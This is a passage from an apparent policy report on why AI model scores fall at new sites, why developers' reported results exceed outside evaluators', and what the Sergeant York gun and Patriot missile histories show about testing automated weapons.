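Conditions can also change over a familiar place. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud and sensor faults to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 pretrained image models. All of them became less accurate, but many still gave high confidence scores. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy on the classification tasks fell to 15%, yet a rule that sent low-confidence images to a human would have sent almost none. Armed forces that plan to have analysts check only the low-confidence cases should test that arrangement in bad weather, because it may fail in the same conditions as the model.

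### Why scores fall

A model can fail at a new site because it has learned the training site instead of the target. During training, it can use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not that feature belongs to the object. If the tanks in the training set stand on one patch of ground and the trucks on another, the ground predicts the label. Held-out pictures from the same places have the same pattern, so the model passes its test. At a new site, the pattern disappears or predicts the wrong label.

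Shaya measured this by hiding the vehicles in MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of military vehicles. With the vehicles visible, the network identified which of ten types was shown in 99.1% of images. With the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, it was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the newer dataset's scene-change test, the ground was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

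But 30.8% is still very poor, so background explains only part of the loss. Buildings and trees can also hide a vehicle, or their echoes can mix with its own. Background also explains only part of the loss with camera traps. When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, errors fell to 8% at familiar cameras and 20% at new ones, so the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

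X-rays contain clues to which hospital took them, and people overlook these clues. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images. The network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, among other things, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

Such marks become harmful when the mix of cases differs between sites. At Mount Sinai 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% at NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. This explains why the model trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone.

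To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. The model trained with equal pneumonia rates scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. The model trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana sample was small, so it is somewhat uncertain how much worse the second model was there, but its higher pooled score was clearly misleading.

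A military test could go wrong in the same way. If testers photograph most of the tanks at one range and most of the trucks at another, a model that recognises the range will appear to recognise vehicles. Its score on the combined images can then be higher than its score at either range. Testing at two sites does not prevent this unless evaluators report each site's results separately and use a similar mix of targets at both.

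The mix can also change because a new kind of target appears. Shaya trained a network on images of most vehicle types at the test angle but withheld images of a few types at that angle. When the nearest training images of the withheld types were 45 degrees away, the network correctly identified only 9.0% of the test images of those types, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without images of any type at the test angle. It labeled most of them as types that were well represented in its training images. An army is likely to have many pictures of its own vehicles and few of an enemy's newest one, so this failure is worth testing for separately.

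A system's performance can fall even when it stays at one site. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) studied a model for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays at a single institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group whose records ran almost a year later.

Even when site and targets are well matched, training may not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may rely on different features, and evaluators cannot distinguish them by testing on data from that source.

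Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting numbers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also diverged more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, although that test had only 287 images.

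Retraining can therefore change a model's results at a new site even if the developer changes only the random seed and the model's score at its original site stays the same.

### Whether accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

However, there is good evidence that models that do better on their home data usually do better elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, on home data and on shifted data, and found that the relation was often very tight. For 162 models on the WILDS satellite images, a straight line through suitably rescaled scores had an R² of 0.984, meaning that home accuracy accounted for about 98% of the variation in accuracy on the later images.

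They also gave a simple mathematical model in which this happens:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, α is the share of the useful signal that remains at the new site, and γ is the factor by which noise grows. If α/γ is 0.7, models that score 80%, 95% and 99% where they were trained score about 72%, 88% and 95% elsewhere. Every model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

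If the relation holds, a buyer can discard weak models using home data alone and save the expensive field trials for the rest. The buyer still needs those trials, because the slope of the line is unknown until some models have been tested at the new site. Even the best of 162 models may be too poor to use.

Larger models with broader pretraining often lose less accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 classifiers with 30 copies of a bigger model pretrained on some 300 million images. On ordinary pictures, the bigger model averaged 86.2% and the smaller one 75.9%. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a test with everyday objects in unusual positions and settings (52.0% to 25.9%), and on the pixelated pictures (55.5% to 19.7%).

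The advantage does not extend reliably to specialised sensors. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on complete MSTAR images but did better when the vehicle was hidden, scoring 79.2%, which means it relied more on the ground around the vehicle. In the new scenes it scored 16.8%, below the ordinary network, although it ranked above that network in the official results. Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that pretraining on satellite and aerial images made models no more stable than pretraining on everyday photographs. Pretraining on images from the right kind of sensor is therefore a weak reason to skip testing at a new site.

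Home accuracy is also least useful for predicting outside accuracy when the candidates are close in accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from poor to excellent, which makes a linear trend easy to see. Among D'Amour's 50 nearly equal classifiers, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22, which was not clearly different from zero. Finalists in a procurement are probably more like D'Amour's classifiers than Miller's models.

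In some settings, a model's accuracy where it was trained does not predict its accuracy elsewhere. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy where they were trained scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The top scores show that the new hospital was evidently not too hard, but nobody could have picked out the models that did well there from their original scores. With simulated cloud and sensor faults, Lehmann and colleagues found that ranking models on clean images was of little use once the damage became severe.

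Models that do better on data like their training data can even do worse elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Hurried labelling of drone video could plausibly create both conditions.

### From hospitals and wildlife to military sensors

The same mechanisms should affect military systems, since they follow from how models learn and not from what the images show, but the drops in performance will probably differ in size. A chest X-ray is taken from a standard position, whereas a radar or drone may see a vehicle from any direction and height. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the statistics of radar images as highly sensitive to the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle, and to whether the image is real or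 simulated. A military model might therefore lose more performance than a medical one, or it might lose less if its users can restrict it to one sensor and a narrow range of angles.

A more basic difference is that the changes between sites in all these experiments arose without regard to the model's weaknesses, whereas an adversary would try to fool the model. Miller and colleagues' mathematics depends on this, because two models with equal home scores can perform very differently if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. The measured drops therefore put no upper limit on the drop that camouflage or decoys could cause.

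There is almost no public data that could settle the matter. American defence research agencies released MSTAR in the late 1990s, but its vehicles all stand in a single grass field, according to the paper on the newer dataset, so it offers no second site for a test. The newer dataset has several scenes but no military vehicles. Collecting it required hiring vehicles and sites, applying for airspace and waiting for suitable weather, which helps explain why few others have done the same. Armed forces may hold better data in secret, but outsiders cannot check what it shows.

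One remedy from wildlife research is also poorly suited to military use. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector to find animals anywhere, then training a local model to identify them from a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Biologists can collect those pictures before they need the results. An army can do the same at its own bases and on allied territory, but it may have no labelled pictures from the place where it expects to fight.

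## Comparisons of developers' results with outside evaluators' results

Outside evaluators often report lower scores than developers do, but they usually also test in a different place, so distribution shift may explain part of the gap. Armed forces seldom publish developers' and outside evaluators' figures side by side. Better comparisons come from hospitals, drug trials and public rankings of language models.

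### One company's hospital models

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, along with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. One of these models estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the first version had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, using the same measure as for the chest X-rays.

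In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. The lack of tuning is a better objection and may explain part of the gap.

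Different definitions of sepsis probably explain another part of the difference in results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Counting those scores can inflate a model's measured accuracy, because a patient who is already on antibiotics is easy to flag. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

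Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The table compares the average AUC in those studies with Epic's own figures:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
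| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row, but by only 0.01 in two of them. A general habit of exaggeration would not explain why the gap is large for sepsis and very small for deterioration.

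Differences between hospitals could explain much of the gap between Epic's results and those of outside evaluators. In one study in the review, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, a spread as wide as the gap between the top of Epic's range and the outside average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range for outside tests, from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's range came from three sites. A developer can test honestly at three favourable hospitals and publish a result that the model will not match at most others.

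Outside evaluators do not always find worse performance than the developer reported. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Two of the 2021 researchers also worked on this study, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier result to hostile testers. However, every site had first tuned the new model to its own patients. Even then, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

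In the same study, the AUC at Michigan depended on the scoring rule. It was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once, but 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during the stay.

Epic's figures for the first version and the Michigan result came from different evaluators and different hospitals, and they used different definitions of sepsis. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to rerun Epic's test on Epic's data and then change one factor at a time.

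### Who pays for a drug trial

Drug research offers many more comparisons. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would.

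The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. An auditor using a checklist would probably have passed them. The bias may enter before the trial begins, for example if a company chooses a weak rival treatment for comparison. A fairly innocent explanation is that companies pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to work. Averages across funders can't show which explanation is right. But the sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, which is harder to excuse.

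A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This suggests that some outside funding is associated with less favourable results, but highly cited trials are not typical, and the two groups may have tested different kinds of product. Publishing the full protocol, the detailed plan of a trial, made no clear difference.

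### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer can report an inflated score even if it runs every test properly. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 500 items. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the best variant will score about 82.7%. If the company reports only that score, it overstates the model's accuracy by about 2.7 points.

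Variants trained on the same data tend to get the same items wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between their results is r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). The table gives the average excess in percentage points:

| Variants tried | 500 items, independent errors | 500 items, r = 0.75 | 5,000 items, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
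| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Retesting the top scorer on fresh items removes the excess, because the luck in its first score does not carry over. If the variants really differ, choosing the top scorer makes sense, but its score is still too high. If the variants' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the top scorer of ten would lead the average by about 3.9 points, and only half of that lead would reflect a real difference in accuracy.

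Developers can produce the same effect gradually by tuning a model to its test set. An engineer who spends months adjusting settings and keeping the changes that raise the score is choosing among hundreds of variants, even if nobody lists them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. According to the paper, the operators let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

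To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point difference corresponds to a vote split of about 52 to 48, and each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise. A company allowed to discard the lower score still gains four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that difference may be real.

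It is unclear how much Meta gained, because the researchers could not see its private scores. Their simulations don't resolve this, since the gain is reported as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Private testing also gives a company visitors' questions to use for training. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

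Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and it does not affect the arithmetic of the two identical copies. Meta did not run the Arena, but having an outsider run the test did not prevent selection, because the favoured developers could still decide which results the public saw.

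### Leaked answers, easy conditions and missing results

Training on test items inflates a score more directly. If 50 of the 500 items leak and the model then gets all of them right, its score rises from 80% to 82% with no improvement elsewhere. *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes how the developers of ChatPULI, a Hungarian language model, put 7,344 prompts from a Hungarian benchmark into its training data. They disclosed this and credited part of the model's improvement to it. Leaks in military imagery may be harder to notice, because near-identical frames from one drone flight can end up in both the training set and the test set.

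A developer can also make a test easier by leaving out difficult cases. On Epic's advice, the 2026 sepsis study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong, Currey and colleagues state the exclusion clearly and warn hospitals about it, but anyone who sees only the AUC will not know about it. A vendor that discards foggy flights as "bad data" similarly removes difficult cases from the test of a vehicle detector.

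Leaving out a whole site has a larger effect. The hypothetical detector from the statistical examples scored 92%, 90% and 78% at three sites. If the developer omits the third site without disclosing it, the average rises from 86.7% to 91%.

Developers can leave rivals out of a report in the same way. *Made in Hungary* notes that the developers of another model, Racka, excluded international models from their comparison because, in their experience, these tend to do worse than models trained in Hungary. The comparison should have tested that belief. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so a model's lead might come from a difference in test procedure. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

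It is hard to measure how much developers overstate their results in general. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) traced 5,079 published results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam-style questions. Only 104 of the results came with the minimum information needed to repeat them, and only 12 of the models had results from both their developer and an outside evaluator.

An outside evaluator can use fresh test data to counter leaks and lucky picks, and can prevent easy conditions by controlling the test plan. Missing results are harder to address, because the evaluator has to know about every run and be free to publish its result. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every submitted score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. A defence ministry could write a similar rule into its contracts and require vendors to log every run on its data.

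### The dispute over vendors' benchmarks

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the US defence department is exposed to all of these problems because it relies on vendors' benchmarks. Their evidence is about who does the testing. They do not compare any vendor's score with an independent score for the same military system, so they cannot show how far off the vendors' figures are.

The only pair of accuracy figures Kane and Chaudhry give came from a user, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In its 2024 evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This suggests that a unit will report unflattering results about a system it has to use, and that the department does not rely entirely on vendors. The National Academies reported in 2023 that Maven's own staff also tested vendors' models. Kane and Chaudhry's stronger point is that the figures are two years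 old and the department has no independent way to check whether the gap has closed.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered the development of standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it named no responsible office and provided no money. They add that Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, and that the department missed the deadlines for both.

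The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants the government to run the benchmarks itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office should:

- test models before it awards a contract, and again after deployment;
- write separate benchmarks for particular regions and missions;
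- keep benchmarks and results in a central repository;
- measure how well people perform together with a model, as well as the model alone.

The memo asks for another $10 million to add to an existing testing and research budget of the same size.

It also describes the arrangement it would replace. Since February 2024 the department has worked with Scale AI, a private company, on a pilot scheme for evaluating models. Scale AI is also developing AI tools with Anduril and Microsoft for American commands in Europe and the Pacific. It is therefore helping to design tests that would apply to its own products.

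Government-run benchmarks would let the buyer choose the conditions and see every result. The evaluator would still have a stake in the results, because the office that would run the benchmarks also promotes the use of AI, and the department has a 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models. Vendors who can see the benchmarks in a central repository can also train on them, so the office would have to keep some of them secret and regularly replace items.

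### What outsiders lack, and what they share with developers

Outside researchers could test Epic's models because they worked at hospitals that had bought the models. Epic still keeps its performance documents behind a customer login, and two of its employees gave the researchers the second version's figures in a video meeting. Outside evaluators of military AI can't buy a targeting system to test it, so they depend on the department or the vendor for access.

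Outside evaluators have less money and time than developers. Singh and colleagues submitted only two identical copies to the Arena because they did not want to use up volunteers' votes, and two copies give at best a rough idea of the noise.

Outside evaluators may also misunderstand how a system will be used. Epic's complaint about the alert threshold had some merit, although it did not explain the low AUC. A rapid response team may accept a rate of false alarms that would exhaust a ward nurse. Similarly, an evaluator has to know whether a vehicle detector will direct an analyst's attention or a weapon before deciding how many false alarms are tolerable.

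Outside evaluators also have interests. Cohere competes with the companies its researchers criticised. An academic may get more attention for exposing a failure than for confirming a vendor's figure, and a testing company may want to win its next contract.

Even a disinterested evaluator with full access can make the same mistakes as the developer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. The programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard for everyone, and the programmers made similar errors on them.

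The same problem affects pairs of evaluators. If two evaluators each independently miss 10% of a system's faults, together they miss only 1%. If half of the faults each one misses are invisible to both, together they miss a little over 5%, so the second evaluator adds much less than it would if their misses were independent.

The 2026 sepsis study has a similar blind spot. It counts a patient as septic only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went untreated counts as not septic. Epic's original definition also relied on clinicians recognising the illness. Although the company and the outside evaluators disagreed on much, neither could detect a case that every doctor had missed.

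Military evaluators face a similar difficulty when analysts label the test images. If neither the vendor's analysts nor the evaluator's can see a camouflaged launcher in a picture, both answer keys will mark the ground as empty, and a detector that finds the launcher will lose a point. A third team of analysts with the same pictures will probably not help. On a range, testers can expose the error by recording where the vehicles stood.

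## Two air-defence case histories, Sergeant York and Patriot

The public record on the US Army's Sergeant York gun contains both the developer's results and an independent verdict. Ford Aerospace developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. Its radar found and classified targets, and a computer directed its twin 40 mm guns. Patriot, a missile system with a much longer history of testing, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither weapon learned from data, so the two cases are evidence about how armed forces test automated weapons and use the results, and only indirectly about learned models.

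### Buying the gun before testing it

*Sergeant York* (1986), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, describes how the Army hoped to get the gun several years sooner. Two companies would build competing prototypes with little government supervision, the Army would test them briefly, and the winner would start production while still correcting its design. The Army planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion. It set 12 firm requirements and 43 that the companies could trade away to save money. One of the companies, Ford, traded away night vision.

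The two prototypes that arrived in 1980 were less mature than the Army expected and had many faults. Ford won the contract in May 1981. The Army then ran a check test to see whether Ford had corrected the faults. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the results indicated it had not. Army and Pentagon officials still supported production in 1982, arguing that the gun met most of its performance requirements. The contract offered fixed prices for orders placed by certain dates, whatever the test results, so waiting for better evidence looked expensive.

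Testers also planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles to measure durability and reliability. They fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles because time ran short and parts kept failing. According to Connor, the data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer events than planned. After Army testers rejected the prototype as unfit for testing, the contractor and the project manager jointly directed some reliability tests. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called this arrangement a departure from normal procedure.

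Production guns became available in 1984. Ford assessed its own tests and reported that the gun met 18 of 26 specifications. Those it failed to meet included target classification, reaction time and the chance of hitting an aircraft that was not manoeuvring. In July, the Army tried three guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas, while Ford did repairs and helped process the data. Army testers reported that the guns could find, track and hit moving targets but had trouble keeping up with tanks and staying in working order. GAO considered this test too short and unrealistic to be conclusive. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put further production on hold until the Army ran more realistic tests.

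### Six of seven aircraft

In June 1985, crews fired the gun, also called DIVAD (Division Air Defense), at remote-controlled jets and helicopters at the White Sands range in New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reports that, according to Ford, the gun destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters. John Krings, the first director of DOT&E, called the limits of these tests "significant". The targets could not manoeuvre or hover as Soviet aircraft would have.

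Denny Smith, a congressman who opposed the gun, also questioned how Ford had counted. He said an Army videotape showed far more than 18 passes by the targets. If so, the gun destroyed a target on fewer than half of the passes, but Ford, by counting aircraft instead of passes, could truthfully report nine of ten targets destroyed. Two guns took part in each test, which gave them more chances. Krings did not suspect tampering, and said Ford's staff at the range had practically no ability to alter the data.

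### One operational test and four verdicts

From December 1984 to May 1985, the Army tested the gun at three sites against the 163 specifications in Ford's contract, and it met 141. However, the system that powered and moved the gun averaged 36 hours between failures, when the contract required 260. The whole weapon averaged 21 hours instead of the required 37. Ford's warranty covered these specifications but not the gun's performance in realistic combat.

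The first realistic test ran from April to June 1985 at two sites. It consisted of half-hour mock battles in which either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun defended friendly forces. The Army had decided in advance that the new gun would count as effective if losses to air attack were 27% to 36% lower than with the Vulcan. The test produced 51 valid trials, which four groups of evaluators interpreted differently:

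| Evaluator | Basis of the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Friendly losses, leaving out some trials | Met the criterion, but was out of action too often |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Friendly losses | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with faults to correct |
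| DOT&E | The same test data | Ineffective and unsuitable for combat, with only a marginal improvement |

Part of the disagreement was statistical. The experimentation centre thought that 51 trials were too few and too varied, so it gave more weight to individual chances to engage. This made the sample much larger, but chances within one mock battle share the same crews, ground and tactics, so they are not independent, just as 200 pictures from one site are not. The test agency made its sample even smaller by leaving out trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. That may have been reasonable, but such an exclusion is easier to trust when evaluators write the rule before they see the results.

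The reliability results were harder to dispute. The Army required the gun to be ready for use 90% of the time, but it was ready at most 64% of the time. The test agency estimated that including time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork would have lowered the figure to 33%.

The Army also accepted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering at long range. The defence department pointed out that these helicopters were beyond the gun's intended range. More tests against the contract could not have exposed this weakness, because a gun that meets its range specification can still be outranged.

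Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He said the improvement over existing weapons was too small to justify completing the purchase. The Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985) put spending at $1.8 billion.

### The latrine fan and the reviewing stand

People who have heard of the Sergeant York usually know it from two stories. In the first, its radar locked onto a latrine fan. The trade paper *Defense Week* reported this, and Ford officials are said to have phoned the reporter and asked him to call it a "building fan" or "exhaust fan". In the second, its guns swung towards a stand full of officers and members of Congress at a 1982 demonstration.

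GAO's report on the cancellation mentions neither incident. The fan story is consistent with the official record, since Ford's own tests showed that the gun had not met its specification for classifying targets. But the official reasons for the cancellation were that the gun could not reach some helicopters and often broke down, rather than the kind of ridiculous computer error that both stories describe.

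### Why Congress created DOT&E

Congress passed the law creating DOT&E in September 1983, almost two years before the gun's cancellation. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress was responding to reports that officials responsible for buying weapons had a conflict of interest when they oversaw operational tests, and that the services were fielding weapons that performed badly after inadequate testing. In 1983, GAO also found unrealistic conditions in tests that the services ran jointly. It thought one cause might be that the test programme came under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering.

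The law forbids full production of a major weapon until DOT&E has reported to the Defense Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and confirmed that the weapon works in combat conditions. The law came too late to stop the first Sergeant York orders. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon could have avoided some of the spending if it had not fought the office's creation.

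DOT&E played a smaller part in the case than the outcome suggests. The Army ran the operational test and collected the data, and its own experimentation centre also concluded that the gun was ineffective. GAO observed that the verdict became more favourable as it moved up through the Army. The defence department disputed this, saying that the centre's report was an early look at incomplete data. Either way, DOT&E could send an unfavourable verdict straight to Weinberger without the Army's approval, which IEEE 1012 calls managerial independence. It also had realistic data partly because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was responsible for weapons development, had demanded proper operational tests in 1984.

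GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) found that DOT&E's staff watched only a limited number of tests, and a year later GAO reported that tests under DOT&E's oversight still tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat. But by 1997 GAO had studied 13 weapons and concluded that DOT&E's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. For example, DOT&E insisted that the Army test a new Apache helicopter alongside the old model. In that testing, the old model fired on friendly forces 34 times and the new one never did.

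### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews had the task of shooting down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general task of shooting at aircraft. Defense Science Board (2005), the public summary of an inquiry by advisers to the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

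But in March and April, Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board described "a complex chain of events and failures" and cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It identified several contributing problems.

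Patriot's software misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, the two kinds of target that crews were there to shoot.

A second check, called Mode IV, should have caught such an error. A ground system sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. Mode IV performed very poorly in Iraq. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, because its equipment or the ground equipment may have failed.

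Batteries could not count on other units to correct the mistake either. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the communication links and software to share what they saw and combine it into one picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Planners had tended to assume that this sharing took place. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases that link was weak too.

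That left the crew, who worked with a largely automatic system and had learned in training to trust its software. Automation makes sense when too many missiles arrive at once for people to handle. In Iraq, however, crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights.

This ratio matters even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. In a test with nine missiles and nine friendly aircraft, almost every missile warning would be correct. In Iraq, the same software would have produced about 41 false warnings and nine correct ones, so 82% of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. Differences in the mix of cases between hospitals distorted the chest X-ray results in the same way. A crew could reasonably have learned to trust warnings during missile drills, but that habit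 would have been dangerous in Iraq.

### What earlier testing had covered

The full report of the inquiry is classified, and the public summary does not list the tests that Patriot had undergone. The summary does show that people already understood some of the failures better than others.

The Mode IV problem was well known from many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. More testing, by any evaluator, would only have found the same fault again.

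Officials had ignored test results on Patriot before. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, ran user tests on an early version of its controls and found that version so prone to error that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software in military accidents, reports that the Army fielded the controls anyway, partly because it had already spent the money. Crews in 2003 may have used a different version. The article argues that operators usually comment on military software only in late tests, when changing the design is too expensive.

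Other failures came from using Patriot in conditions that its designers had not expected. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown during the computer's long run. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer so long without restarting it. In 2003, there were few missiles, the skies were crowded and the batteries were poorly connected. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating rules, displays and software "a poor match" for these conditions.

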